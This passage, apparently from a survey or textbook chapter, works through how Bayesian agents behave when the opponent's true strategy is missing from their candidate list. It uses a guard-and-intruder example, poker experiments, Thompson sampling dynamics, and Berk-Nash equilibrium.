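
Against library members, the whole-posterior response scored below 0.07 with very little evidence (five observed hands in Leduc hold'em). Against mixtures, it scored between 0.07 and 0.15. Against opponents outside the library, it scored around 1 or worse at every sample size, including 46,800 hands of Leduc hold'em. With that many hands, a method that needs no library scored 0.058.

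The benchmark is harder to beat than it sounds because Nguyen and colleagues drew the outside opponents' action probabilities evenly from all the possibilities, so their average strategy is random play. The library still led the agent to responses no better than those it could have found by ignoring the evidence.

When the agent had to learn while playing 4,680 hands of Leduc hold'em, the library-based methods and one older estimator had average scores between 1.6 and 3.9 against outside opponents. Nguyen and colleagues' own library-free method scored 0.49. Making it explore by playing randomly with probability 0.1 at each decision raised its score to 1.4. Random moves are a cruder way to explore than sampling from a posterior, but the result shows that exploring can hurt the agent's play more than the knowledge it gains helps over thousands of hands.

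A list of ten candidates worked far better in Kuhn poker than a list of 48 did here, probably for two reasons. Kuhn poker has only six situations in which the opponent might act, so a random candidate is much more likely to lead to a good response. The Kuhn poker candidates also came from the same prior as the opponents, while Nguyen and colleagues built their library separately.

Well-chosen candidates can make up for the absence of the opponent's true strategy. In three-player Kuhn poker, Ganzfried and colleagues drew candidates from a distribution centred on an equilibrium strategy instead of random play. Their agent played against exact equilibrium players and a variety of real programs, some of which might have changed their play during the match. Using the whole-posterior response, it did significantly better than all of them, although none came from its prior. Competent programs probably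 play more like an equilibrium than like a random strategy, so some candidates may have been fairly close to the programs' actual strategies. Ganzfried and colleagues also gave every action at least a small probability in the central strategy, so that one surprising move would be less likely to eliminate an otherwise good candidate.

### Reusing prepared responses

Bayesian policy reuse assumes that the agent will face a new task. In *Bayesian Policy Reuse*, Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy (2015) give the agent a library of policies and records of how well each one did on tasks it has already solved. In one example, a base station sends drones to look for poachers, whose tactics are different every time. The agent has only a few attempts, so it can't learn a new policy from scratch.

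The agent keeps a probability for each known task, chooses a policy, plays it for a whole episode, and observes a signal such as the payoff. It then multiplies each task's probability by the likelihood of that signal under that task, and normalises. In a game, each known task is an opponent strategy that the agent has met before, and the probabilities measure how closely the new opponent resembles each earlier one.

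The agent can also choose a policy by expected improvement, a common alternative to sampling a task or playing against the most probable one. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) uses this rule. The agent first finds the highest average payoff that any policy offers under its current beliefs, then plays the policy most likely to earn more than that. Suppose a safe policy always earns 5, while a risky one earns 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The highest average is 5, and only the risky policy can exceed it, so the agent plays the risky one although its average is only 4.

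Rosman and colleagues measure regret only against the best policy in the library. They also treat two tasks as the same type if every policy in the library earns nearly the same on both. Suppose the library in the guard game contains only "always guard Left" and "always guard Right". Both policies earn 0.5 a night against an intruder who tosses a coin and against one who strictly alternates, so the two intruders count as the same type. By this measure, the agent has no regret against either intruder, although a guard who worked out the alternation would earn twice as much against the second.

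Some later versions can add to the library. Yang and colleagues describe two earlier extensions. BPR+ learns a new policy when it meets an unfamiliar opponent, while Bayes-Pepper handles more complex games but can't deal with an unknown strategy. Their own method, Bayes-ToMoP, also allows for an opponent that is trying to predict the agent.

Bayes-ToMoP tracks its win rate over a fixed number of recent episodes. If the rate falls below a threshold, the agent infers that none of its policies suits the opponent and starts learning a new one, assuming that the opponent's strategy stays fixed while it learns. Suppose the right policy would win 70% of episodes and the threshold is 50%. Over ten episodes, chance alone would cause a false alarm about 5% of the time. Over 20 episodes, it would do so about 2% of the time, but the agent would take longer to detect a real change. Yang and colleagues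 found that Bayes-ToMoP did better than earlier methods against several kinds of opponent in competitive two-player games. They compared whole algorithms, so their results don't isolate the effect of the response rule.

An agent with a fixed policy library can keep playing suboptimally when its opponent uses a strategy the library doesn't cover. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) gives the example of an agent built for an opponent that switches among three known strategies, one of them tit-for-tat. If the opponent adds a fourth strategy, the agent adapts poorly and plays suboptimally after most of the opponent's switches.

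In *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026), the agent scouts its opponent's buildings and units and estimates how likely it is to be facing each class of opponent from training. During training, it explores by sampling a possible payoff for every plan against every class, then averages each plan's samples, weighted by the class probabilities. During evaluation, it uses average payoffs instead of samples. It treats an unfamiliar opponent as a mixture of known classes and hedges across them.

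## When the missing strategy is fixed and fully observed

Poker experiments mix the effects of a missing strategy with those of luck, hidden cards and opponents that learn. The guard game can separate these effects. Suppose the intruder comes Left with the same probability q every night, whatever has happened before, and no candidate on the agent's list has this probability. As before, the agent learns the same thing whichever gate it guards.

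### Where the posterior settles

After n nights, the log odds of candidate c over candidate b are

ln(prior odds) + Σ ln(c(move) / b(move))

where the sum runs over the intruder's moves. The terms of the sum are independent and have the same distribution, so by the law of large numbers their average approaches its expected value. Write D(c) for the KL divergence of c from the truth. Dividing both c(move) and b(move) by the true probability of the move shows that the expected value of each term is D(b) − D(c). The prior odds contribute a fixed amount, which matters less and less as n grows. In the long run, therefore,

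log odds of c over b ≈ n × (D(b) − D(c))

If b has the smallest divergence on the list, the odds of any other candidate c over b shrink roughly as exp(−n × (D(c) − D(b))). Because the list is finite, the total weight of the other candidates also goes to zero, and the posterior concentrates on b. The prior can delay this but not prevent it, as long as it gives b a positive probability.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved a general version of this result that also covers continuous ranges of candidates. The posterior concentrates on a set Berk called the asymptotic carrier. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) notes that this set consists of the candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, and that for many well-behaved families it contains only one candidate. If the true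 strategy is on the list, its divergence is zero and the posterior concentrates on it.

Once the posterior has concentrated, the three ways of using it are almost identical, as in the poker matches. The other candidates' weights shrink so fast that a sampling agent draws them only a finite number of times, however long the game lasts.

A high posterior probability shows only that a candidate fits better than its rivals. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* gives an example that can be adapted to the guard game. One hypothesis is that the intruder comes Left with probability 0.1. The other is that this probability is below 0.1, with all values in that range equally likely. If the intruder comes Left every night, the odds on the first hypothesis after n nights are n + 1 to 1. After 99 nights the agent is 99% sure of the first hypothesis, which gave Right a 90% chance every night, even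 though the intruder never went Right.

### When the best fit leads to the right gate

Suppose the candidates are A and B, with Left probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the true probability is 0.55. The divergences are about 0.050 for A and 0.135 for B. The log odds of A rise by an average of 0.085 a night, so the odds take about 54 nights to reach 100 to 1. The agent then guards Left and catches the intruder 55% of the time, which is the best it could do even if it knew the true probability.

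With these two candidates, the agent eventually settles on the gate the intruder uses more often, for any fixed probability of Left other than 0.5. This happens because the posterior depends only on the number of Lefts minus the number of Rights, which requires the two candidates to be symmetric.

### When the best fit leads to the wrong gate

Suppose instead that the candidates come Left with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, and the true probability is 0.6. The divergences are

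D(0.9) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.311

D(0.4) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ 0.081

The posterior therefore concentrates on 0.4, and the best response to that strategy is to guard Right. The agent then catches the intruder 40% of the time. Guarding Left would catch it 60% of the time, and choosing a side by coin toss would catch it 50%.

The 0.9 candidate favors the correct gate, but its probability of Left is too high. Each Left multiplies its odds relative to the 0.4 candidate by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, while each Right divides them by 0.6/0.1 = 6. One Right therefore more than cancels two Lefts, and the intruder comes Left only one and a half times as often as Right. After 20 nights with 12 Lefts and 8 Rights, the odds favor the 0.4 candidate by about 100 to 1.

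Actual sequences vary, so after 20 nights the 0.9 candidate still has a 25% chance of being ahead. The table shows the probability of catching the intruder on the next night, averaged over all the sequences the agent might have seen. The agent starts with even odds on the two candidates and tosses a coin if they are tied.

| Nights seen | Posterior-mode play | Thompson sampling | Whole-posterior response |
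|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

All three methods get worse as the agent learns more. The whole-posterior response starts well because the candidates' equally weighted average is 0.65, which favours guarding Left. It keeps guarding Left as long as the 0.9 candidate has weight above 0.2. Fixing that weight at 0.4 would give exactly the true probability, since 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6, but Bayes' rule does not keep it there.

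The agent did worse because the list included a second candidate that fit better. With only the 0.9 candidate, it would have guarded Left every night and caught the intruder 60% of the time.

This error occurs whenever the true probability lies between 0.5 and the point at which the two candidates fit equally well. For candidates a and b, with a above b, that point is

ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) / [ln(a/b) + ln((1 − b)/(1 − a))]

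which is about 0.688 for 0.9 and 0.4. Plain distance is not a reliable guide to which candidate will win. A true probability of 0.67 is closer to 0.9 than to 0.4, but the posterior still settles on 0.4. The range of errors widens as the higher candidate becomes more extreme.

| Candidates | True probabilities that lead to the wrong gate | Largest loss a night |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | None | 0 |
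| 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.50 to 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 0.99 and 0.4 | 0.50 to 0.82 | 0.64 |

*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) proves that posterior weights still shrink at a rate set by the gap in divergence when the intruder's moves depend on what happened earlier. For a finite list of candidates, the main requirement is that each candidate's average log-likelihood relative to the truth converges over time.

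One of Shalizi's examples is a process that produces one of its two symbols only in runs of even length. In the guard game, this would be an intruder who always comes Left after an odd number of Lefts in a row and otherwise tosses a coin. In the long run, the intruder comes Left on two-thirds of nights. Since 0.667 is below 0.688, an agent with the candidates 0.9 and 0.4 settles on 0.4 again and catches the intruder a third of the time. Guarding Left every night would catch the intruder two-thirds of the time, which is the best that even a guard who knew the pattern could do.

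### A bound on the loss

The earlier bound on the loss from a slightly wrong model has a simple counterpart based on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With two gates, this distance is the difference between the two probabilities of Left.

Let d be this distance between the true strategy q and the candidate c, and suppose all payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Replacing q by c then changes the expected payoff of any action by at most d. Write U(a, x) for the expected payoff of action a against strategy x. If a\* is the best response to q and a is the best response to c, then

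U(a\*, q) ≤ U(a\*, c) + d ≤ U(a, c) + d ≤ U(a, q) + 2d

The first and last steps replace one strategy with the other. The middle step holds because no action does better than a against c. The agent therefore loses at most 2d per round. Ganzfried and Sun note that the same kind of reasoning works for many other distance measures.

In the example with 0.9 and 0.4, the agent settles on a candidate 0.2 from the truth, so the bound is 0.4 a night, while the actual loss is 0.2. The bound is loose here because guarding Right does clearly better than guarding Left against the 0.4 candidate, so the middle step overstates the loss by 0.2. If the candidate were 0.499 and the truth 0.7, the agent would guard Right and lose 0.4 a night, almost exactly the bound of 0.402. So no smaller multiple of d would work in general.

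By Pinsker's inequality, d is at most √(D/2), where D is the KL divergence, so the loss is at most √(2D). A divergence of 0.005 guarantees a loss of no more than 0.1 a round. In the example, the guarantee is 0.40 for the 0.4 candidate and 0.79 for the 0.9 candidate, although responding to the 0.9 candidate would lose nothing. The posterior concentrates on the candidate with the better guarantee, which isn't always the one whose best response loses less. The agent can't calculate the guarantee from its posterior, because the posterior depends only on the differences between divergences. Two candidates with divergences of 0.005 and 0.235 produce the same average change in the odds as two with 0.5 and 0.73.

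### Tied candidates

If the true probability is exactly at the tie point, the log odds have no average tendency to rise or fall, but they don't stay near zero. *likelihood ratio model selection* (2020) splits the log odds into a part that comes from the gap in divergence and grows in proportion to n, and a part that comes from chance and grows like √n. When the gap is zero, only the chance part remains. After many nights the agent is almost certain of one candidate, and it is equally likely to have settled on either.

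*The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) illustrates this with a fair coin and two candidates that give heads probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The data favour neither candidate, but after 1,000 tosses the posterior gives one of them more than 99% in 73% of cases, and after a million tosses in 99.1%. The agent does not settle on that candidate permanently, either. *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors* (Huggins and Miller, 2020) notes that a candidate's probability may swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever as the data accumulate, and proposes steadying it by averaging over resampled versions of the data.

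Whether a tie hurts the agent depends on its response to each candidate. If the intruder tosses a fair coin, guarding either gate earns 0.5, so the agent's swings are harmless. Dai and colleagues describe another harmless case, where tied candidates recommend the same action and only the agent's beliefs are unstable. The swings do reduce the agent's earnings if the candidates are 0.9 and 0.4 and the true probability is 0.688. On any late night, the agent has about an even chance of guarding the wrong gate, which earns 0.38 less on average than the right one, so its expected loss is 0.19 a night. This loss is uneven over time because the agent is usually almost certain of one candidate and stays at one gate for long periods.

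Exact ties are rare, but near ties cause similar problems for a long time. Yang and Zhu replace the 0.4 candidate with 0.42, which fits a fair coin slightly better than 0.6 does, so the posterior must eventually concentrate on it. After 1,000 tosses, the worse candidate still has a posterior above 99% in 14.8% of cases. The chance of this stays above 1% for all sample sizes from 36 to 11,611 tosses. This happens when one candidate is too low and the other too high. If both are too low, such as 0.4 and 0.42, the posterior soon concentrates on the better one.

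Suppose the candidates in the guard game are again 0.9 and 0.4, and the true probability is 0.7. This is just above the tie point, so the agent will eventually favor 0.9 and guard Left. But the 0.4 candidate is ahead in about 37% of runs after 100 nights and about 21% after 1,000. In most of the runs where it is ahead after 1,000 nights, the agent gives it more than 99% probability.

Yang and Zhu became interested in the problem through evolutionary biology, where Bayesian methods often give near-certain support to conflicting family trees of species when researchers change the model or which species they include. They suggest that competition between almost equally wrong models may be a major cause.

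### Moves that a candidate rules out

In the limiting case of the table of errors, the higher candidate predicts Left every night. Suppose the other candidate still predicts Left with probability 0.4, and the true probability is 0.95. "Always Left" is wrong only one night in 20, and its best response, guarding Left, is correct. But it gives Right zero probability, so the first Right eliminates it, which takes 20 nights on average. The agent then guards Right for the rest of the game and catches the intruder 5% of the time instead of 95%.

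Allowing even a tiny chance of a Right avoids this. A candidate that comes Left with probability 0.999999 has a divergence of about 0.49, compared with 0.70 for the 0.4 candidate, so the posterior concentrates on the first and the agent guards Left.

If the intruder's moves rule out every candidate, the posterior becomes undefined. Albrecht and colleagues give an example with two types, one that always plays action A and one that always plays action B. Each round, the opponent picks one of the two types at random, with equal probability. The agent's list includes both types but not the strategy of switching between them. Once the opponent has played both actions, each type has assigned zero probability to an action that was played. Every weight is then zero, and Bayes' rule divides zero by zero. The chance that this has happened is 50% after two rounds and 87.5% after four.

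Convergence theorems usually exclude such cases by assumption. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, require every observation that can occur to be possible under every candidate. Shalizi's weaker condition lets some candidates have infinite divergence, as long as they don't have all the prior probability. If they do, Shalizi writes, the paper's methods "seem to be of no use".

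## When the agent's own moves shape the evidence

An intruder who comes Left with the same probability every night gives the agent the same evidence whichever gate it guards. But many opponents react to the agent, so the agent's move affects what it sees, which changes its beliefs and its next move. If every candidate strategy is wrong, this loop can keep the agent at the worse gate forever or prevent its beliefs from ever settling.

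### An intruder who notices the guard

Suppose the intruder sometimes spots the guard before choosing a gate. Its chance of coming Left then depends only on where the guard stands tonight. This rule is fixed and isn't meant to exploit the agent's learning. The candidates are again A and B, under which the intruder comes Left with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 wherever the guard stands, so both are wrong.

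Since only the guard's position tonight matters, the best response to this intruder is to stay at the gate with the higher catch rate, and regret is measured against doing that. Tossing a fair coin no longer guarantees 0.5 a night, because that guarantee depended on the intruder not seeing where the coin had sent the guard.

Each Left still adds 0.847 to the log odds of A over B, and each Right takes the same amount away. The average nightly change is called the drift, and it now depends on the gate. If the intruder comes Left with probability q while the agent guards a particular gate, the drift at that gate is

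Δ = 0.847 × (2q − 1)

This is the KL divergence of B minus that of A, both measured against what the intruder does when the agent guards that gate. Thompson sampling guards Left with probability P(A), so its overall drift is

P(A) × Δ(Left) + (1 − P(A)) × Δ(Right)

Dai and colleagues classify the long-run behavior of Thompson sampling with two wrong candidates by the signs of the two drifts. They study an agent that chooses between two actions and learns only from its reward. The guard game fits because the guard can tell from a catch or a miss which gate the intruder used.

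| Case | Drift while guarding Left | Drift while guarding Right | Long-run beliefs | Long-run loss per night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | Towards A | Towards B | Settle on A or B, depending on luck | Zero at the better gate, the full gap at the worse one |
| Uniform dominance | Towards one candidate | Towards the same candidate | Settle on that candidate | Zero or the full gap |
| Self-defeating | Towards B | Towards A | Never settle | The gap times the share of nights at the worse gate |
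| Agreement | Either | Never observed | Settle on the better fit at the shared gate | Zero or the full gap |

The "gap" is the difference between the two gates' catch rates. The first three cases assume that guarding Left is the best response to A and guarding Right is the best response to B. In the agreement case, both candidates have the same best response, shown here as Left.

Dai and colleagues give the regret under uniform dominance as zero, but this is not true in general, because a candidate can fit better everywhere and still have the wrong best response. In the earlier example with candidates 0.9 and 0.4 and a true probability of 0.6, the evidence favours the 0.4 candidate at both gates, so the agent ends up at the worse gate. Their formula for longer lists of candidates does allow for this.

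Thompson sampling explores only when the best move differs between its candidates. Suppose the two candidates come Left with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, while the real intruder comes Left 55% of the time when the agent guards Left and Right 65% of the time when it guards Right. The agent guards Left whichever candidate it draws, and it becomes sure of the 0.6 candidate. It loses 0.10 a night compared with guarding Right, but it never finds this out because it never guards Right.

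The same two candidates can produce any of the other three cases, depending on the true average rewards. In simulations by Dai and colleagues, one candidate predicted average rewards of 1 and −1 for the two actions, and the other predicted −1 and 1. When the true averages were 0.7 and −0.7, the first candidate dominated. Averages of 0.6 and 0.2 made both candidates self-confirming, and averages of −0.2 and −0.6 made both self-defeating. In each case, the simulated beliefs behaved as the classification predicts.

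### Beliefs that never settle

Suppose the intruder comes Left 45% of the time when the agent guards Left, and comes Right 35% of the time when the agent guards Right. It avoids the guard more often than not, especially when the guard is at Right. The agent does best by guarding Left every night, which earns 0.45 a night on average.

While the agent guards Left, the net number of Lefts falls by 0.1 a night on average, which counts against A. While it guards Right, the net number rises by 0.3 a night, which counts against B. Each candidate therefore loses ground whenever the agent acts on it. The count can't run off in either direction, so its average change over a long period must be zero. If f is the share of nights on which the agent guards Left, then

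−0.1 × f + 0.3 × (1 − f) = 0

and f is 0.75. The agent catches the intruder on 0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.425 of nights. It loses 0.025 a night compared with always guarding Left, and the loss never fades, so regret is linear. Tossing a coin would do worse, at 0.40.

Posterior-mode play and the whole-posterior response also guard Left on 75% of nights. The calculation uses only the two drifts and the count staying near zero, and the count stays near zero under any rule that guards Left when the agent is sure enough of A and Right when it is sure enough of B. The exploration built into sampling therefore neither helps nor hurts here in the long run.

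Under sampling, the agent is more than 95% sure of A on about 44% of nights and of B on about 3%. Someone who checked the posterior on one of those nights would probably conclude that the agent had identified its opponent.

To prove that beliefs keep moving, Dai and colleagues track the squared distance between the log odds and the point where the overall drift is zero. If s is that distance, g is the size of the drift back towards the balance point and v is the average squared step, the squared distance changes on average by

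−2 × s × g + v

Far from the balance point, the first term outweighs the second, so the log odds always return to it. Their proof assumes that rewards vary continuously, and the probability distribution of the agent's beliefs then approaches a fixed shape. In the guard game, the net count switches between even and odd each night, so the distribution alternates between two shapes. This does not affect the long-run averages.

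### Locking onto the worse gate

Suppose the intruder tends to come to the gate the agent is guarding. It comes Left 55% of the time when the agent guards Left, and Right 65% of the time when the agent guards Right, so guarding Right is better by 0.10 a night. But while the agent guards Left, it sees more Lefts than Rights. This supports A, whose best response is to guard Left. Both candidates are self-confirming in this way, so the agent eventually stays at one gate for good, and it could be either gate.

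For posterior-mode play, the answer comes from a standard result about random walks. If each step goes up with probability p > 0.5 and down otherwise, a walk that starts one step above zero never returns to zero with probability 1 − (1 − p)/p. With one net Left, the agent guards Left, so p is 0.55 and the chance of never returning is 2/11, or 0.18. With one net Right, it guards Right, so p is 0.65 and the chance is 6/13, or 0.46.

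When the count is zero, the agent tosses a coin to choose a gate, and the intruder comes Left with probability 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.45. Each time the count leaves zero, it therefore escapes to the Left side with probability 0.45 × 0.18 = 0.082 and to the Right side with probability 0.55 × 0.46 = 0.254. Otherwise it returns to zero and tries again. The chance that the agent ends up at Left is

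0.082 / (0.082 + 0.254) ≈ 0.24

Sampling takes more work, because the step probabilities change with every count. Let h(k) be the chance of ending up at Left from k net Lefts, and let u(k) be the chance that tonight's intruder comes Left, which is 0.55 × P(A) + 0.35 × (1 − P(A)). Considering one night at a time gives

h(k) = u(k) × h(k + 1) + (1 − u(k)) × h(k − 1)

which rearranges to

h(k + 1) − h(k) = [(1 − u(k)) / u(k)] × [h(k) − h(k − 1)]

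Each increase in h is a known multiple of the one before. The increases add up to 1, because h goes from 0 far on the Right side to 1 far on the Left side. If the increase from k = 0 to k = 1 counts as one unit, the increases below k = 0 total 2.18 units and the rest total 7.77. The chance of ending up at Left from even odds is therefore 2.18/9.95, or about 0.22.

Sampling does slightly better because it still guards Right on some nights when A is ahead, and those nights produce evidence against A. This advantage depends on how extreme the candidates are. With candidates 0.55 and 0.45, the agent becomes confident more slowly, and sampling locks onto Left with probability 0.12. With candidates 0.9 and 0.1, that probability is 0.24. Posterior-mode play gives 0.24 in all three cases because it depends only on which candidate is ahead.

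Early luck strongly affects where the agent ends up. After four net Lefts, a sampling agent is 97% sure of A but still has a 39% chance of ending up at Right. After four net Rights, its chance of ending up at Left is only about 2%, because evidence for B builds up faster. An appendix by Dai and colleagues gives the lock-in probability as −Δ(Right) / (Δ(Left) − Δ(Right)), which would be 0.75 here. But this is the probability of A at which the overall drift is zero, not the lock-in probability. Their main theorem instead defines the lock-in probability by a one-step equation like the one for h.

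Planning ahead doesn't help the agent escape. Under both candidates, the intruder ignores the guard, so a planner expects to learn the same amount at either gate and has no reason to test the other one. Deliberate random exploration can help, but it adds about as much loss as it prevents. If the agent picks a gate at random on a fraction ε of nights and otherwise uses posterior-mode play, then when it is sure of A, the net number of Lefts changes by 0.1 − 0.2ε a night on average. The agent must therefore explore on more than half of all nights before the evidence for A starts to weaken. With that much exploration, it always settles on B, but it guards Left on about a quarter of nights and loses 0.025 a night. By comparison, the expected long-run loss from sampling is 0.22 × 0.10, or 0.022 a night.

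### A seller with the wrong demand curve

Dai and colleagues show how both patterns can arise from an ordinary mistake about customers. A seller believes that raising the price by 1 loses one sale, but isn't sure how many people want the product. It thinks average sales at price p are either 12 − p or 8 − p, so the best price is 6 or 4, respectively.

Suppose customers are more sensitive to price than the seller thinks, and true average sales are 15 − 2p. At a price of 6, the seller sells 3 on average. The high-demand candidate predicts 6 and the low-demand candidate predicts 2, so the evidence favours the low-demand candidate, whose best price is 4. At a price of 4, the seller sells 7 on average. The candidates now predict 8 and 4, so the evidence favours the high-demand candidate, whose best price is 6. The evidence shifts at the same average rate in both directions, so the seller charges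 each price half the time. It earns an average of 23 a period, but would earn 28 if it always charged 4. Someone watching the price go up and down might think that demand was changing.

If customers are less sensitive to price than the seller thinks, the seller can get stuck instead. Suppose true sales are 7.5 − 0.5p. The seller sells 4.5 at a price of 6, which is closer to the high-demand prediction, and 5.5 at a price of 4, which is closer to the low-demand prediction. Sales at each price therefore support the candidate that led the seller to charge it. The seller settles on one price forever, and if that price is 4, it earns 5 less per period than it would at 6.

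### More than two candidates

With M candidates, Dai and colleagues track M − 1 log odds, each comparing one candidate with a fixed reference candidate. The best response to each candidate has its own drift, which is now a list of M − 1 numbers. Under Thompson sampling, the overall drift is the average of these lists, weighted by the posterior.

If no set of weights makes this average zero, the log odds run off to infinity and the posterior moves towards a smaller group of candidates. The same test then applies to the survivors. If some set of weights does balance, the outcome depends on what happens nearby. Drift that always points firmly back towards the balance point keeps all the candidates in play, as in the self-defeating case. Drift that points away from it leads to elimination. (One three-candidate illustration in the paper has the labels "self-confirming" and "self-defeating" the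 wrong way round.)

A new candidate can help or hurt even if it is also wrong. The self-defeating intruder from earlier comes Left 45% of the time when the agent guards Left and 65% when it guards Right. Suppose the list also includes C, who comes Left with probability 0.55. C fits better than B at both gates, so B's probability falls toward zero. The best response to both A and C is to guard Left, so the agent stays there and becomes sure of C. This ends the cycle and the loss, and the agent earns 0.45 a night.

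If C's probability of Left is 0.48 instead, C again fits better than B at both gates, and B again dies out. But the best response to this C is to guard Right. A gains on C while the agent guards Right and loses to C while the agent guards Left, so the survivors are self-defeating. The drifts now balance when the agent guards Left on only 28% of nights. The agent then catches the intruder 37.8% of the time and loses 0.072 a night, nearly three times as much as with A and B alone.

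If the drifts are random, with positive and negative values equally likely, beliefs will rarely keep moving among all the candidates on a long list. Dai and colleagues calculate that the chance that some set of weights balances all M candidates is then 2^(1 − M), which is 25% for three candidates and 0.2% for ten. Real lists are less random, since candidates often share a best response and therefore a drift. In a game with two actions, only the share of rounds spent on each can adjust, so barring exact ties, at most two candidates can stay in contention.

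In an earlier working paper, Dai (2025) proved that the posterior concentrates exponentially fast on the candidates that no other candidate outpredicts under every action. Among those candidates, the posterior may never settle. In simulations of up to 20,000 rounds, the agent assumed that its reward was a quadratic function of its action, but the true curve had a dip that no quadratic could reproduce. The most probable candidate kept changing, and regret per round levelled off above zero.

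### Berk-Nash equilibrium

Berk's theorem identifies the best-fitting candidate when the evidence comes from a fixed source. If the evidence depends on the agent's behaviour, so does the best fit. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a resting point for this loop. A strategy is a Berk-Nash equilibrium if some belief satisfies two conditions:

- the strategy is optimal given the belief;
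- the belief gives positive probability only to candidates with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, where the truth is what happens when the agent follows that strategy.

With several players, both conditions apply to each of them. If every player's model includes the truth and the data are enough to identify it, the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others. If the models include the truth but the data aren't enough to rule out every alternative, it reduces to self-confirming equilibrium, in which players, such as an agent that folds forever against a bluffer, may be wrong about things they never observe.

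The self-confirming intruder produces two simple equilibria, one in which the agent guards Left and believes in A, and one in which it guards Right and believes in B. Against the self-defeating intruder, neither is an equilibrium, because the evidence at each gate favours the other candidate. There is still a mixed equilibrium, in which the agent guards Left 75% of the time and considers A and B equally likely. At even odds both gates look equally good, so any mixture is optimal, and when the agent guards Left 75% of the time, the two candidates fit the evidence equally well. A sampling agent can't stay at this equilibrium, because at even odds it guards Left only half the time, but in the long run it still guards Left on 75% of nights.

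Esponda and Pouzo prove that if players' behaviour converges, it converges to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. Behaviour may not converge, and Dai and colleagues give the self-defeating case as an example. Players can't reach every equilibrium just by starting from a suitable prior, but Esponda and Pouzo show that they can reach any of them if they look only one round ahead and sometimes make mistakes that shrink over time.

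The definition also covers infinitely many candidates. In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, an instructor sees a student's first performance, praises or criticises it, and then sees a second. The two performances are independent draws from the same bell curve, so the instructor's words have no effect. But the instructor believes the second performance will equal the first plus an effect of praise or criticism, and learns the size of each effect from experience. Poor performances are usually followed by better ones and good performances by worse ones, so criticism seems to help and praise seems to do harm.

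The instructor also incurs a penalty for a dishonest verdict, in proportion to how far the performance was from average. If the penalty is 2 per standard deviation, the instructor in equilibrium criticises every performance less than 0.88 standard deviations above average, which is 81% of them. In the resulting data, criticism appears to raise the next performance by 0.33 and praise appears to lower it by 1.43. Given those estimates, 0.88 is the best cut-off. An instructor who knew the truth would criticise only the worse half. The mistake causes an average loss of 0.26 per student, and the instructor can't discover it by collecting more data, even while continuing to give both praise and criticism.

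### The same trap with the truth among the possibilities

An agent can reach a false equilibrium even when no strategy is missing. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026), in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II*, study an agent whose model has the right form. The agent chooses a number x and observes α + βx plus noise. It doesn't know α or β, but its prior covers every possible pair of values.

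In one of their examples, a firm shifts its advertising effort by x, which costs x²/2 and produces average sales of α + βx. The firm does best by setting x equal to β. Suppose the true values are α = 1 and β = 2, but the firm believes α = 2 and β = 1. It sets x to 1 and expects sales of 3, which is also what it gets on average. Its sales therefore give it no reason to change its beliefs, although its average profit is 2.5 and could be 3. To find the error, it would have to keep trying other values of x.

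Kaji and colleagues prove that even a firm that plans ahead, and so values what it would learn, can experiment too little to escape a false equilibrium of this kind. Under some regularity conditions on payoffs, if the firm discounts future profit at any fixed rate and starts with fairly strong beliefs near the equilibrium, it can remain there with probability as close to 1 as we like. When a belief is already strong, a small experiment costs little, but the information it provides is worth just as little, so the firm experiments less and less before it can learn the truth.

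They compare this with Thompson sampling, which has well-known learning guarantees in suitable bandit problems. In their setting, under similar regularity conditions, no strategy with a positive chance of learning the true values is optimal for an agent that discounts the future. An optimal planner therefore knows in advance that it won't learn them. This extends the earlier contrast between planning and sampling in the bluffing game, where the planner folded forever only if bluffers were rare enough.

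### Failing at a task forever

Some games end when the players reach a goal, so an agent can get stuck without receiving any payoff that would reveal the problem. *On Convergence and Optimality of Best-Response Learning with Policy Types* (Albrecht and Ramamoorthy, 2014) gives an example in which two players finish their task as soon as they both choose the same action, L or R. The other player alternates, starting with L. The agent's only candidate strategy for that player also alternates, but starts with R.

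In the first round the agent expects R and plays R, while the other player plays L. In the second the agent plays L and the other player plays R. This pattern repeats forever. The agent expects to finish the task every round, but the action it rejected would have finished it. An agent that chose by coin toss would need two rounds on average.

If the only candidate gives L zero probability, the first round rules it out and Bayes' rule can't produce a posterior. The trap remains if the candidate instead deviates from its pattern 1% of the time. As the only candidate, it keeps a posterior probability of 1, so Thompson sampling always draws it and the agent keeps choosing the wrong action.

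Albrecht and colleagues call a list like this critical. A list is critical if there is a set of unfinished situations that the agent may enter but then never leaves, even though at every point inside the set some action could lead to the goal, both in the agent's estimation and in fact. This last condition excludes tasks that are impossible.

A list of candidate strategies can be inaccurate without being critical. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy give the agent two other candidates against the same alternating player. One always plays R, and the other repeats L, R, R. Each predicts that player's moves correctly only about half the time. But both correctly predict R in the second round, and one correct prediction then is enough, so the agent finishes by that round whatever its posterior is.

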